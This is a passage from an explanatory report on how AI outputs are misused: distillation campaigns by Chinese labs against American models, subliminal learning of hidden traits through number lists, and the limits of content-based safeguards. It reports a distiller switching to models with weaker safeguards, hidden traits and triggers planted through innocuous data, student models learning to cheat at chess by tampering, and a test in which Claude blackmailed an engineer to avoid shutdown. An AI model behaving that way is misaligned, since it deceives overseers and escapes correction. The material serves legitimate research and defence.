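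Article 50(2) also places no duty on the person who removes a mark. Under the code, signatories' terms of use must prohibit tampering with metadata, but developers of open-source models only have to mention this prohibition as good practice in their documentation. Someone who runs such a model on their own computer may be able to switch the marking off. The European rules will therefore be most effective at identifying content from people who use commercial services and have no reason to hide its origin.

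## Outputs as training data for rival models

Most of the harms described so far can come from a single recording, picture or message, but distillation needs a large collection of ordinary outputs. Distillation also became the subject of a dispute between governments in 2026, after American companies and agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

### How distillation works

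Distilling a commercial model takes three steps:

1. The student's developer chooses prompts that cover the skills it should learn, such as mathematics or programming.
2. The teacher answers the prompts, and the developer saves the answers.
3. The developer trains the student to give the saved answers a higher probability.

Suppose x is a prompt and the teacher's answer consists of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. A student with parameters θ learns by reducing the loss

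L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p_θ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. If the student gives "therefore" a 20% chance at a point where the teacher wrote it, that token adds 1.61 to the loss. Once training has raised the chance to 80%, it adds only 0.22. After many such adjustments, the student tends to continue a text as the teacher would, even when the text is new to it.

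*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces distillation to Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, who introduced it for image classification in 2015. Companies still use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In 2023, Stanford University's Alpaca project showed that outsiders could easily do something similar. The researchers fine-tuned a small Meta model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, and it learned to follow instructions much as a commercial chatbot did.

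### What teaches a student most

A student model can learn from the teacher model's final answers, its reasoning traces (the step-by-step working before each answer), or the probabilities it gave to every possible token. *ReAD* (2026) compares training on all three.

A student model often learns very little from a bare answer. In one problem from Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues' *The Distillation Game* (2026), Jack drives 37,000 miles every four months, and the task is to find how far he drives in nine years. A student trained only on the answer, 999,000, learns to give that number for that question. The reasoning trace explains that a year has three four-month periods, so Jack drives 111,000 miles a year and 999,000 in nine years. Those steps still work when the numbers change. Writing them out also lets a model solve a problem in stages, because each result becomes part of the input for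 the next token.

To prevent distillation, several companies hide their models' full reasoning traces or show users only a summary. Summaries may not be enough, because Allouah and colleagues found that student models trained on summaries from leading commercial models still gained noticeable ability.

Token probabilities add information about the words the teacher could have chosen. If the teacher writes that the sky is "overcast", the saved answer doesn't show that "grey" was almost as likely. A student with access to the teacher's probabilities, q, can reduce a fuller loss,

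L(θ) = − Σₜ Σᵥ q(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) log p_θ(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where v runs over the whole vocabulary. The first loss equals this one on average if the teacher picks its words according to q, so a developer without the probabilities can partly make up for them by collecting more answers.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026) that commercial services generally don't reveal enough for the fuller method, in which a student model learns to match the teacher's probabilities. That may not hold back a large competitor much. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), matching those probabilities raised the score of a student model with 0.6 billion parameters by 4.3 points on a test of olympiad mathematics, but made no difference at 4 billion parameters and lowered the score by one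 point at 8 billion.

A teacher can also act as a grader. In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the teacher supplies the scores, its entire output may be a number from one to ten. Paraphrasing that number would not make it less useful, and the number contains nothing a content filter would block.

### How close students come to their teachers

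The Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model, R1, into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family to test how much a student model can learn. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the scores on two tests of competition mathematics (AIME and MATH) and one of advanced science questions (GPQA). Parameter counts include only the parameters active at any one time.

| Model | Parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
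|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

About 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough for this kind of distillation. The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but lost more than half of it on the other two tests, so a single benchmark can be a misleading measure of how much a student has learned. Epoch AI also warns that distilled models may be tuned to well-known benchmarks and do worse elsewhere.

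### The disclosures of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. It attributed to them more than 16 million exchanges made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

On 10 June, Anthropic wrote to two US senators, Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, about a larger campaign that it linked to Alibaba. A news report carried by Euronext puts the campaign at more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes campaigns by seven Chinese labs and attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone.

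| Disclosed | Developer | Exchanges (more than) | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | 150,000 | Not stated |
| February | Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | Not stated |
| February | MiniMax | 13 million | Not stated |
| June | Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| September | Alibaba | 151 million | May to July |
| September | Moonshot AI | 23 million | May to July |
| September | DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
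| September | Zhipu (Z.AI) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| September | Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The September report gives no totals for the other two labs, SenseTime and MiniMax. Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have complained about distillation, in reports that Toner (2026) cited in testimony to the US Senate in April.

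Anthropic published an approximate example of the prompts it had seen, in which the user asks Claude to act as an "expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge" and to support its conclusions with complete reasoning. A real analyst might write the same prompt. According to Anthropic, the pattern reveals a campaign, because variations of such a prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. A filter that examines only a single request and its answer cannot detect that pattern.

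The volumes were far beyond normal use. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. At that rate, it would have taken about 25 minutes to collect as many examples as were used to train Alpaca.

Some of the exchanges began with sincere questions. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers as if its own Kimi model had written them, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period it forwarded almost 300,000 requests. SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors who had recorded other people's conversations with Claude. The people who wrote these requests weren't trying to distill anything, so even someone who judged their intentions perfectly would have found nothing wrong.

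In one campaign, Zhipu tried to collect answers to cybersecurity problems from Claude Fable, but gave up because the model's cyber safeguards made the answers less useful. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. It makes sense that safeguards hindered this campaign, because a request to break into a computer system looks suspicious by itself, unlike a request to analyse data.

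### The American government's advisory

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development and said DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the cost of the data obtained through distillation.

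As written, the advisory's account of DeepSeek can't be right, because its dates conflict. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and an earlier model, V3. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. R1 itself came out in January 2025. DeepSeek later released updated versions of R1 and V3, and the agencies may have combined several campaigns in one list. Even so, the conflict is a reason to be careful with the advisory's other details.

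The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which was released on 16 July 2026. But Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, written in August, that Fable 5 probably came too late to have affected K3. Anthropic's September report doesn't settle the matter. It says that the vast majority of the requests Moonshot forwarded in that ten-day period went to Opus, a different Claude model.

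### How much distillation explains

The disclosures count exchanges, which are an uncertain guide to how much a student model learned. Zhipu, for example, used many of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it doesn't say how large the gains were.

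The counts also come from a company that competes with the firms it accuses. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the American policy group SCSP, supports stronger action against distillation but describes the counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified. It also cautions that Chinese models could be catching up for other reasons.

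Lambert roughly converts the February figures into tokens. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, with MiniMax collecting most of them. He thinks that much data could make a meaningful difference, because Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens at a comparable stage of training. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. The September figures are much larger. If Alibaba's exchanges were of similar length, they would amount to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens.

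Having another model's outputs doesn't guarantee a better model. Lambert notes that outputs from some teacher models unexpectedly make the student worse, and that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. He also thinks distillation matters less than it used to. It is useful for giving a model its first examples in a new field, but much of the later improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which the student has to practise on its own answers. He doubts that strong American models do much of the grading at that stage, since they would be too expensive and their scores too unreliable.

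In April, before the larger campaigns came to light, Epoch AI estimated that distillation could cut the computing power a developer needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Some leading American companies have about ten times as much computing power as their Chinese competitors, so distillation would narrow the gap without closing it. Epoch AI calls its evidence patchy. That evidence includes the R1 students and Olmo 3. Olmo 3 was trained partly through distillation, and it outperformed other open models of its size after training on about a sixth as many tokens.

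Other observers also think distillation's role has been overstated. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation gives models a good start in reasoning but is far from the main cause of Chinese progress. Chan told a congressional committee in April that the campaigns were serious, but pointed to original research by Chinese labs that American researchers recognise as genuine.

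The best evidence that distillation matters a lot may be what happens when it becomes harder. In November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.AI had missed its planned release date for GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. The claim rests on one anonymous source, and Z.AI released a smaller model that week that it says performs as well as much larger ones. The report fits the view that distillation speeds up Chinese developers by some months, but is harder to reconcile with the view that they could make little progress without it.

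### Who is harmed

The most obvious victim is the provider, which pays to develop a skill that a competitor can copy at a fraction of the cost and sell for less. Some distillers pay for the answers they collect, but those payments don't cover the research behind the model. When a distiller uses stolen credit cards or account keys, their owners also lose money.

The campaigns also exposed data from the accused companies' own customers. According to Anthropic, requests that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi passed to Claude contained names, email addresses and confidential company data, and one request included working login details for a Russian government database. The customers almost certainly did not know that Anthropic was receiving their data.

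Anthropic argues that distillation is a public danger mainly because a student model can acquire the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. The company says that a student's general reasoning improves even when the collected answers have nothing to do with biology or hacking, and that this can help it reach dangerous abilities in those fields. That is plausible, since reasoning is useful in every field, but Anthropic hasn't published the measurements. A student may also pick up traits that no reader of the answers would notice. If the student is an open-weight model, its maker can't withdraw it later.

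Military use is another concern. TechRadar describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents in which military researchers used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train defence systems. One example in SiliconANGLE (2026) involves a cyberwarfare unit and GPT-3.5, which was far behind the best models by 2026. The review is clearer evidence of the military's interest than of how much it gained.

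The argument about safeguards is incomplete, because a Chinese model developed without distillation would also lack Anthropic's safeguards. Distillation therefore harms the public mainly by bringing such a model sooner. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones. If distillation has shortened that lag considerably, stopping it would give governments and companies more time to prepare for each new ability. A few extra weeks would help the public little, and the harm from distillation would then be mostly to the provider.

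Restrictions would also have drawbacks for the public, because cheap open-weight models benefit many people, including American businesses. Nearly 200 US startups have urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese models, according to the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026).

### The dispute over legitimacy

Chinese officials deny the accusations and defend the technique. In its July statement, the Ministry of Commerce said that the United States had no evidence and was applying a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models had appeared too soon after the American ones to depend on them. After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral and common practice and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against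 Chinese companies, as reported in Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

The timing argument has some force against particular claims, such as the one about Fable 5 and Kimi K3, but it is weaker as a general defence because distillation can be quick. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

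Nobody seriously disputes that distillation is common. Anthropic calls it legitimate in general, and Lambert describes training on model-written data as arguably the most useful everyday method in AI research. He adds that building on a model someone else owns arguably always counts as distillation, which would include his own work on Olmo 3. SCSP therefore objects to unauthorised distillation, and condemns using deception to get around access rules. On this view, the campaigns are wrong because they used false accounts. This is a clear line, but it leaves open whether a company that used honest accounts and openly ignored the terms would be doing anything worse than breaking a contract.

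Another reply is that the providers did the same thing to others. SiliconANGLE reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, pointed out the irony of Anthropic's complaint, given that the company had trained on huge amounts of internet data without asking permission. This doesn't excuse the use of stolen credit cards, but it makes it difficult for a provider to argue that learning from a published novel is fair while learning from a chatbot's answers is theft. The novelist's complaint may even be stronger, because American copyright protects a novel but generally not purely AI-written text.

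### Terms of use and the law

Without copyright, providers rely mainly on their terms of use, which typically prohibit customers from using outputs to develop competing models. Stanford restricted Alpaca to academic research partly because of such a clause. But Lambert wrote in February that providers had taken no action against smaller developers, and that researchers had largely stopped worrying about these clauses by late 2024. The terms also bind only those who agreed to them, and a lab that buys transcripts from a reseller may never have done so.

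Any effect the terms have may fall mostly on companies that want to obey them. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that a Western developer could lawfully use Kimi, a Chinese open model, as a teacher for its own model, Inkling, but would have broken the terms for GPT or Claude by using them the same way. Sequoia invests in technology companies and has an interest in looser rules, but the difference in terms is real. If Kimi did learn from Claude, the developer may have lawfully acquired some of Claude's abilities indirectly.

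American law has no specific rule against distillation. Creating accounts with false identities and stolen cards can be a crime whatever the purpose, though prosecuting people in China is difficult. Export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips but don't cover unauthorised distillation (Osmonbekov, Fortune, June 2026).

The US government has so far relied on warnings. In an April memo, described in Alper and Khanna's *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models*, the White House promised to share information with American companies and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later threatened sanctions. The government could also add the accused companies to the Entity List, which would restrict their access to American technology. As of mid-October it had not done so or adopted a comprehensive policy on distillation,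 according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), a bill in the House of Representatives, targets the use of AI outputs to train rival models. Congress had not passed it by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) called for its adoption to gain time for safety work.

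The strongest measure to take effect so far is a Commerce Department rule that, since 19 November, has required licences aimed at limiting Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Developers need such chips to train a model on another model's outputs, as they do to train one from scratch, so the rule makes those outputs harder to use but does not restrict their collection. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad.

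## What training data carries that a reader cannot see

A student model trained on another model's solutions to mathematics problems learns mostly what the solutions show. But training data can also change a student model in ways unrelated to what the data appears to contain.

Two files of training data might each contain 10,000 short lists of three-digit numbers that look random to any reader. If a developer trains one copy of a chatbot on each file and then asks both copies for their favourite animal, one might name the owl far more often than before, while the other answers as it always did. Someone who had checked the files by reading them would have had no grounds for approving one and rejecting the other.

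### The owl experiment

Researchers have produced this result many times. Alex Cloud and colleagues first described it in a 2025 paper, *Subliminal Learning*. Nature published their study in April 2026, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Subliminal learning occurs when a student model acquires a trait of its teacher from data that seem unrelated to the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

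1. The teacher receives a system prompt, an instruction that a model processes before the conversation begins. It tells the teacher that it loves owls, for example.
2. The researchers ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers.
3. They discard any reply that contains something other than numbers and separators in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists. The student starts as the same model as the teacher but never receives the system prompt about owls.
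5. They ask the student about its favourite animal in many different wordings.

The student chose owls 12% of the time before training and more than 60% afterwards, according to Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*. The method also worked for another animal and for a favourite tree, and when the teacher wrote computer code or reasoning traces instead of number lists.

Training on thousands of number lists might change a model's answers about animals regardless of which model wrote the lists. Cloud and colleagues therefore also trained students on lists from a teacher with no preference for owls, and those students did not develop one. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) used a similar control to study whether number lists can change how a model represents pictures. Students of teachers with a trait shifted towards it by 5.44% on average, compared with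 −0.08% for students of a neutral teacher.

Another control tested whether particular "owl numbers" carried the preference. Cloud and colleagues shuffled the teacher's numbers across all its replies, keeping every number but destroying the order. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) report in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the shuffling sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, so the arrangement of the numbers seems to matter in that model.

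Cloud and colleagues also tried to find the trait in the data. They inspected the lists themselves, asked language models to classify them, and put many examples into a model's prompt to see whether the preference would emerge. None of these methods detected it reliably. A model that acquired the preference when trained on the lists did not acquire it from examples in its prompt.

### The theorem about a small step

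Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why a student might move towards its teacher even on unrelated data. Suppose both models start with the same parameters, θ₀, and the teacher acquires its trait through one small gradient step, Δ_T, which changes its parameters in the direction that reduces its training loss fastest. The student then takes one small gradient step towards matching the teacher's output on some input x.

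The argument is short if the student's loss is half the squared difference between the two outputs. Let J be the matrix that describes how the output on x responds to small changes in the parameters. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ_T, and the student's step is approximately

Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T,

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, take the product of the two steps:

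Δ_S · Δ_T = η |JΔ_T|² ≥ 0.

A square cannot be negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction or, at worst, at right angles to it. The teacher's step reduced the loss for learning the trait, so the student's step will generally reduce it too. This holds even if x has no connection with the trait.

The theorem assumes identical starting parameters, very small steps, and a student that matches the teacher's full output. The owl experiment meets only the first assumption. Its teacher got the trait from a prompt, and its student took many steps and was trained only on the numbers the teacher generated, not the probabilities behind them. The theorem therefore makes the result less mysterious, but it doesn't predict how strong the effect will be or rule out transfer between models with different starting parameters.

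Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer a more concrete explanation for language models. They found that telling a model it loves cats has much the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal calculations. The vector changes what the model says about animals and slightly changes which numbers the model picks. A student that learns to pick numbers the same way acquires a similar vector and, with it, the liking for cats.

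When Blank and colleagues removed the vector while the teacher wrote its number lists, the lists lost nearly all their effect on students. They also tested 16 animals. For four of them, including raccoons and frogs, adding the vector did not change a model's stated preference, and students did not pick up the preference from number lists either.

### Whether LoRA causes the effect

Many researchers fine-tune models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small added set. If W₀ is a matrix of original parameters, the model uses

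W = W₀ + (α/r) BA,

where training changes only the narrow matrices B and A. The rank, r, is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α is a scaling factor. A matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million parameters. At rank 8, B and A have only 64,000 between them, whereas full fine-tuning would adjust all 16 million.

In June 2026, Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. They trained students on 10,000 number lists at many LoRA ranks, and the effect grew and then shrank as the rank increased. The best rank differed between animals, and a preference for dolphins never appeared. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

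Nief and colleagues also found that the effect usually depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. One student model was trained on lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using the standard system prompt for Qwen, Alibaba's model. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with that prompt, but in 12.9% with no system prompt and 19.9% with a prompt that called it ChatGPT. In other students, switching off the added parameters only where the model processed the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on behaviour dependably.

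Later experiments contradict the claim that LoRA is necessary. Tang and colleagues found subliminal learning in the small model Pythia-160M with full fine-tuning. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) reply to Nief and colleagues that the best learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, depends on the rank. Once they tuned it separately for each rank, the effect no longer rose and then fell as the rank increased. It was strongest at the lowest ranks and declined steadily from there.

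The amount of data also mattered. With 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student trained at rank 1 named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly.

Feng and colleagues suggest that LoRA helps because it limits how much a student can change. A student with more freedom can memorise 10,000 lists individually, but one with less freedom, or with far more lists to learn, may have to find a simpler change that accounts for all of them, perhaps a liking for cats. In support of this, they found that penalising large parameter changes also strengthened the effect. Training on the same 10,000 lists 40 times was a poor substitute for new lists, at least at higher ranks.

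Nief and colleagues were still right that LoRA makes a large difference with the amounts of data most studies use. Their finding about system prompts also stands, because Feng and colleagues tested students only with the training prompt. A company that trains a student on a teacher's outputs and then deploys it with a different system prompt might see much less of the teacher's trait.

*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples. That would rule out accidental transfer from a few stray outputs, but commercial distillation can involve millions.

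### Skills and cheating

A favourite animal is harmless, so it matters whether more complicated traits can spread the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then collected its answers to unrelated instructions. They removed examples containing words about counting or spelling and kept 11,000 of the rest. Students trained on these improved from 27.3% to 44.1% on a letter-counting test, or to 59.8% when training changed only some parts of each model. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6%.

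In another experiment, the teacher tended to cheat at chess by tampering with the game, but wrote only number lists for its students. The students cheated or tried to in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model and at most 7.3% for any control group. Students can also learn when to behave a certain way. One teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students, trained only on numbers, did the same in 23.5% of such cases and never otherwise.

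The chess students, and the French-speaking students behind the 23.5% figure, learned from the teacher's token probabilities, which commercial services generally don't reveal. When students had only the numbers the teacher produced, Dubiński and colleagues needed 4.5 million lists to pass on the French rule, and the rate peaked at 17.0%. The letter-counting students learned from ordinary text, so their result is more relevant to commercial distillation. Dubiński and colleagues caution that they have not established how much any of this matters in practice.

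### Transfer between different models

Cloud and colleagues found that a liking for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues found the same for letter counting. A Nemotron student with a Qwen teacher scored 9.5%, while its control scored 9.3%. The student could learn the skill, since direct training on letter counting raised its score to 80.9%.

Blank and colleagues' explanation fits these failures. Different models represent owls with different internal numbers, so a vector that changes one model's choice of digits will not usually have the same effect in another.

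However, Tang and colleagues found weak transfer between models that differ in almost every respect. They compared pairs of small open models and counted the runs in which a student was more likely than any control student to name the target animal. A model's "initialization" is its random parameters before any training.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
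|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initialization, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initialization, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initialization and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Some of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after training long enough to damage the students' general command of language. Transfer was easier when students learned from the teacher's probabilities. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) adds that traits can pass between different models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions, but the meaning of those answers may contain faint clues to the trait.

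Rival developers usually distill models whose base differs from their own, so hidden traits are probably a minor part of what they acquire. The risk seems greater when a company trains a new model on an older version's outputs, or when several developers build on the same open-weight model. In those cases, the developer doing the training is the most likely to be harmed.

### Content as read and effect as data

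The change that a data set produces in a student model depends on the data, the student's starting parameters and the training method. Someone who reads the data examines only the first of these, and notices only some of its features. In the experiments, readers could not tell the owl lists from ordinary ones, and the same 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats produced a strong preference with one training method and almost none with another. The content a reader sees therefore doesn't determine the effect of training on it, which is a problem for any safeguard that judges only content.

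The number lists meet the form and quantity tests for use as raw material. Their form matters because "a list of random numbers" describes them well to a reader, but a student model would learn nothing about owls from that description. Their quantity matters because the student needs thousands of them. Form matters less in ordinary distillation, since a student can learn mathematics just as well from reworded solutions.

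Training data can change a model's preferences even when no teacher model generated the data. In a preliminary study, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) generated lists of truly random numbers and changed student models' favourite animal by having them skip selected numbers during training. The numbers that worked best varied between models, and even between versions of one model that differed only in their random starting parameters and the order of their training data. Because the numbers' effect depends on the model that learns from them, it would be misleading to call them a hidden message about an animal.

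Training on harmless-looking data can also make a model more capable of harm. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that open-weight models trained on harmless answers from safeguarded models closed about 40% of the gap in harmful capability between them and an unrestricted leading model.

### What a detector could find

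The signal can be detected. If two files had exactly the same statistical properties, students trained on them would on average turn out the same. They turn out differently, so the files must differ in some measurable way. Training a student and asking for its favourite animal is one way to detect the signal, but it takes a lot of compute and works only for someone who knows which model to train and what to ask.

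Methods that need fewer resources can also work. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, compared the outputs of eight teachers, each of which favored a different rare animal, after banning some of the characters that had distinguished them. In 45 of 48 cases, the pattern in one half of a teacher's outputs was closer to the pattern in its other half than to any other teacher's, compared with six expected by chance. Each half contained 12,288 answers, so the method needs a large sample, as detecting a faint text watermark does. It also needs outputs from other teachers for comparison, which an inspector with a single unfamiliar file would not have.

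In some models, much of the signal lies in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues counted the first numbers in a biased teacher's replies, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in another family, OLMo. Counting numbers might therefore reveal the bias in one model's data but not in another's.

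Inspectors could also examine how the data would change a model. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that the parameter changes a biased teacher's data would produce correlate with the vector behind the bias. They consider this promising for checking data. But people and language models can often spot subtle traces of the teacher's preference in one type of data that Feng and colleagues describe, which is made from filtered answers to ordinary questions.

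The signal can be hard to remove even after it is found. When Kim and Choi banned the character that most clearly revealed a trait, another began to stand out in 102 of 192 combinations of model, trait and output format. Their widest ban reduced the trait that students acquired to about a quarter, but left the outputs of two of the teachers 81% as different as before. A detector that measured only such differences could therefore keep flagging data that had lost most of its effect.

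## Whether safety training on content can prevent these harms

If the harm in an output doesn't show in its content, training a model to judge content looks like the wrong safeguard. The argument for this view has three premises:

1. Content-focused safety training makes a model's behaviour depend on what the request and the answer say.
2. When people use outputs as raw material, honest and harmful users often send the same request and want the same answer.
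3. A rule that uses only the request and the answer treats identical cases alike.

When honest and harmful users make the same request, the model must either help both or refuse both. Suppose two customers upload recordings to a speech service and ask it to read "my voice is my password" in the recorded voice. One has lost her speech and is using old recordings of herself. The other has a recording of a stranger whose bank account he wants to enter. Both requests contain the same words and a sample of ordinary speech, so the model cannot tell from them which customer is honest.

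The argument works for pairs like this one, but real requests are not always so closely matched. What training can achieve depends on how much harmful requests differ from honest ones, and a standard result in statistics gives the exact relationship.

### The single-exchange bound

An exchange is one request together with its answer. Let H(z) be the share of harmful exchanges that are exactly z, and B(z) the share of honest ones. The total variation distance between harmful and honest traffic is

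TV(H, B) = ½ Σ |H(z) − B(z)|,

where the sum runs over all possible exchanges. The distance is 0 if both groups of users produce every exchange equally often, and 1 if no exchange ever comes from both groups.

Now take any rule that refuses exchange z with probability r(z). Its detection rate, the share of harmful exchanges it refuses, is Σ r(z)H(z). Its false alarm rate is Σ r(z)B(z). Subtracting one from the other gives

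detection rate − false alarm rate = Σ r(z) (H(z) − B(z)) ≤ TV(H, B).

The sum is largest when the rule always refuses the exchanges that are more common among harmful users and never refuses the rest, because it then includes all the positive differences and none of the negative ones. Since H and B each add up to 1, the positive and negative differences cancel out, so the positive ones make up half of the total in the definition. The same limit applies whether the rule is a list of banned words or the most capable model.

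Suppose that an unusually long prompt appears in 6% of harmful exchanges and 4% of honest ones, and that nothing else distinguishes them. Then

TV = ½ (|0.06 − 0.04| + |0.94 − 0.96|) = 0.02,

so no rule can have a detection rate more than 2 percentage points above its false alarm rate. Refusing every long prompt reaches this limit. A developer who insisted on stopping 90% of the harmful exchanges would have to refuse at least 88% of the honest ones.

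Refusing every long prompt would be hard to justify if harmful exchanges are rare. If one exchange in 1,000 is harmful, the rule would stop 60 harmful exchanges per million and refuse 39,960 honest ones, or 666 for each harmful one it stops.

A developer can stop half of the harmful exchanges while refusing no more than 1% of the honest ones only if the distance is at least 0.49. There seem to be no published measurements of the distance for voice cloning, distillation or the other main cases. Measuring it would require a sample of exchanges known to be harmful, and the provider of a speech model rarely learns that somebody used a recording to impersonate a bank's customer.

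A real rule may also fall well short of the bound, because two groups can differ in ways a reader doesn't notice, as the number lists in the owl experiment did.

Harmful users can make their requests harder to distinguish from honest ones by writing as honest users do, but only if they want the same things. Someone collecting solutions to mathematics problems, for example, wants exactly what a student wants. This imitation works less well for someone collecting ways to break into computer systems, because far fewer honest users ask for those.

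The bound covers one exchange at a time, and evidence pooled over many exchanges can separate the two groups much better.

### Training on form and on reasons

Content-focused training depends on content by definition, so the objection to the first premise amounts to saying that developers can train on something else. OpenAI did this when it rewarded GPT-4o for speaking in one of a few preset voices. That training avoids the dilemma because the model gives everyone the same voices, so it doesn't have to tell honest users from harmful ones. But it works only with a fixed list of acceptable forms, which a voice-cloning service doesn't have.

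Another possibility is that a model trained on good reasons will recognise kinds of harm that its training never covered. The best evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which studied fictional dilemmas where an AI agent could do something clearly wrong to reach its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests.

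Training the model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained why the wrong action was wrong, the rate fell to about 3%.

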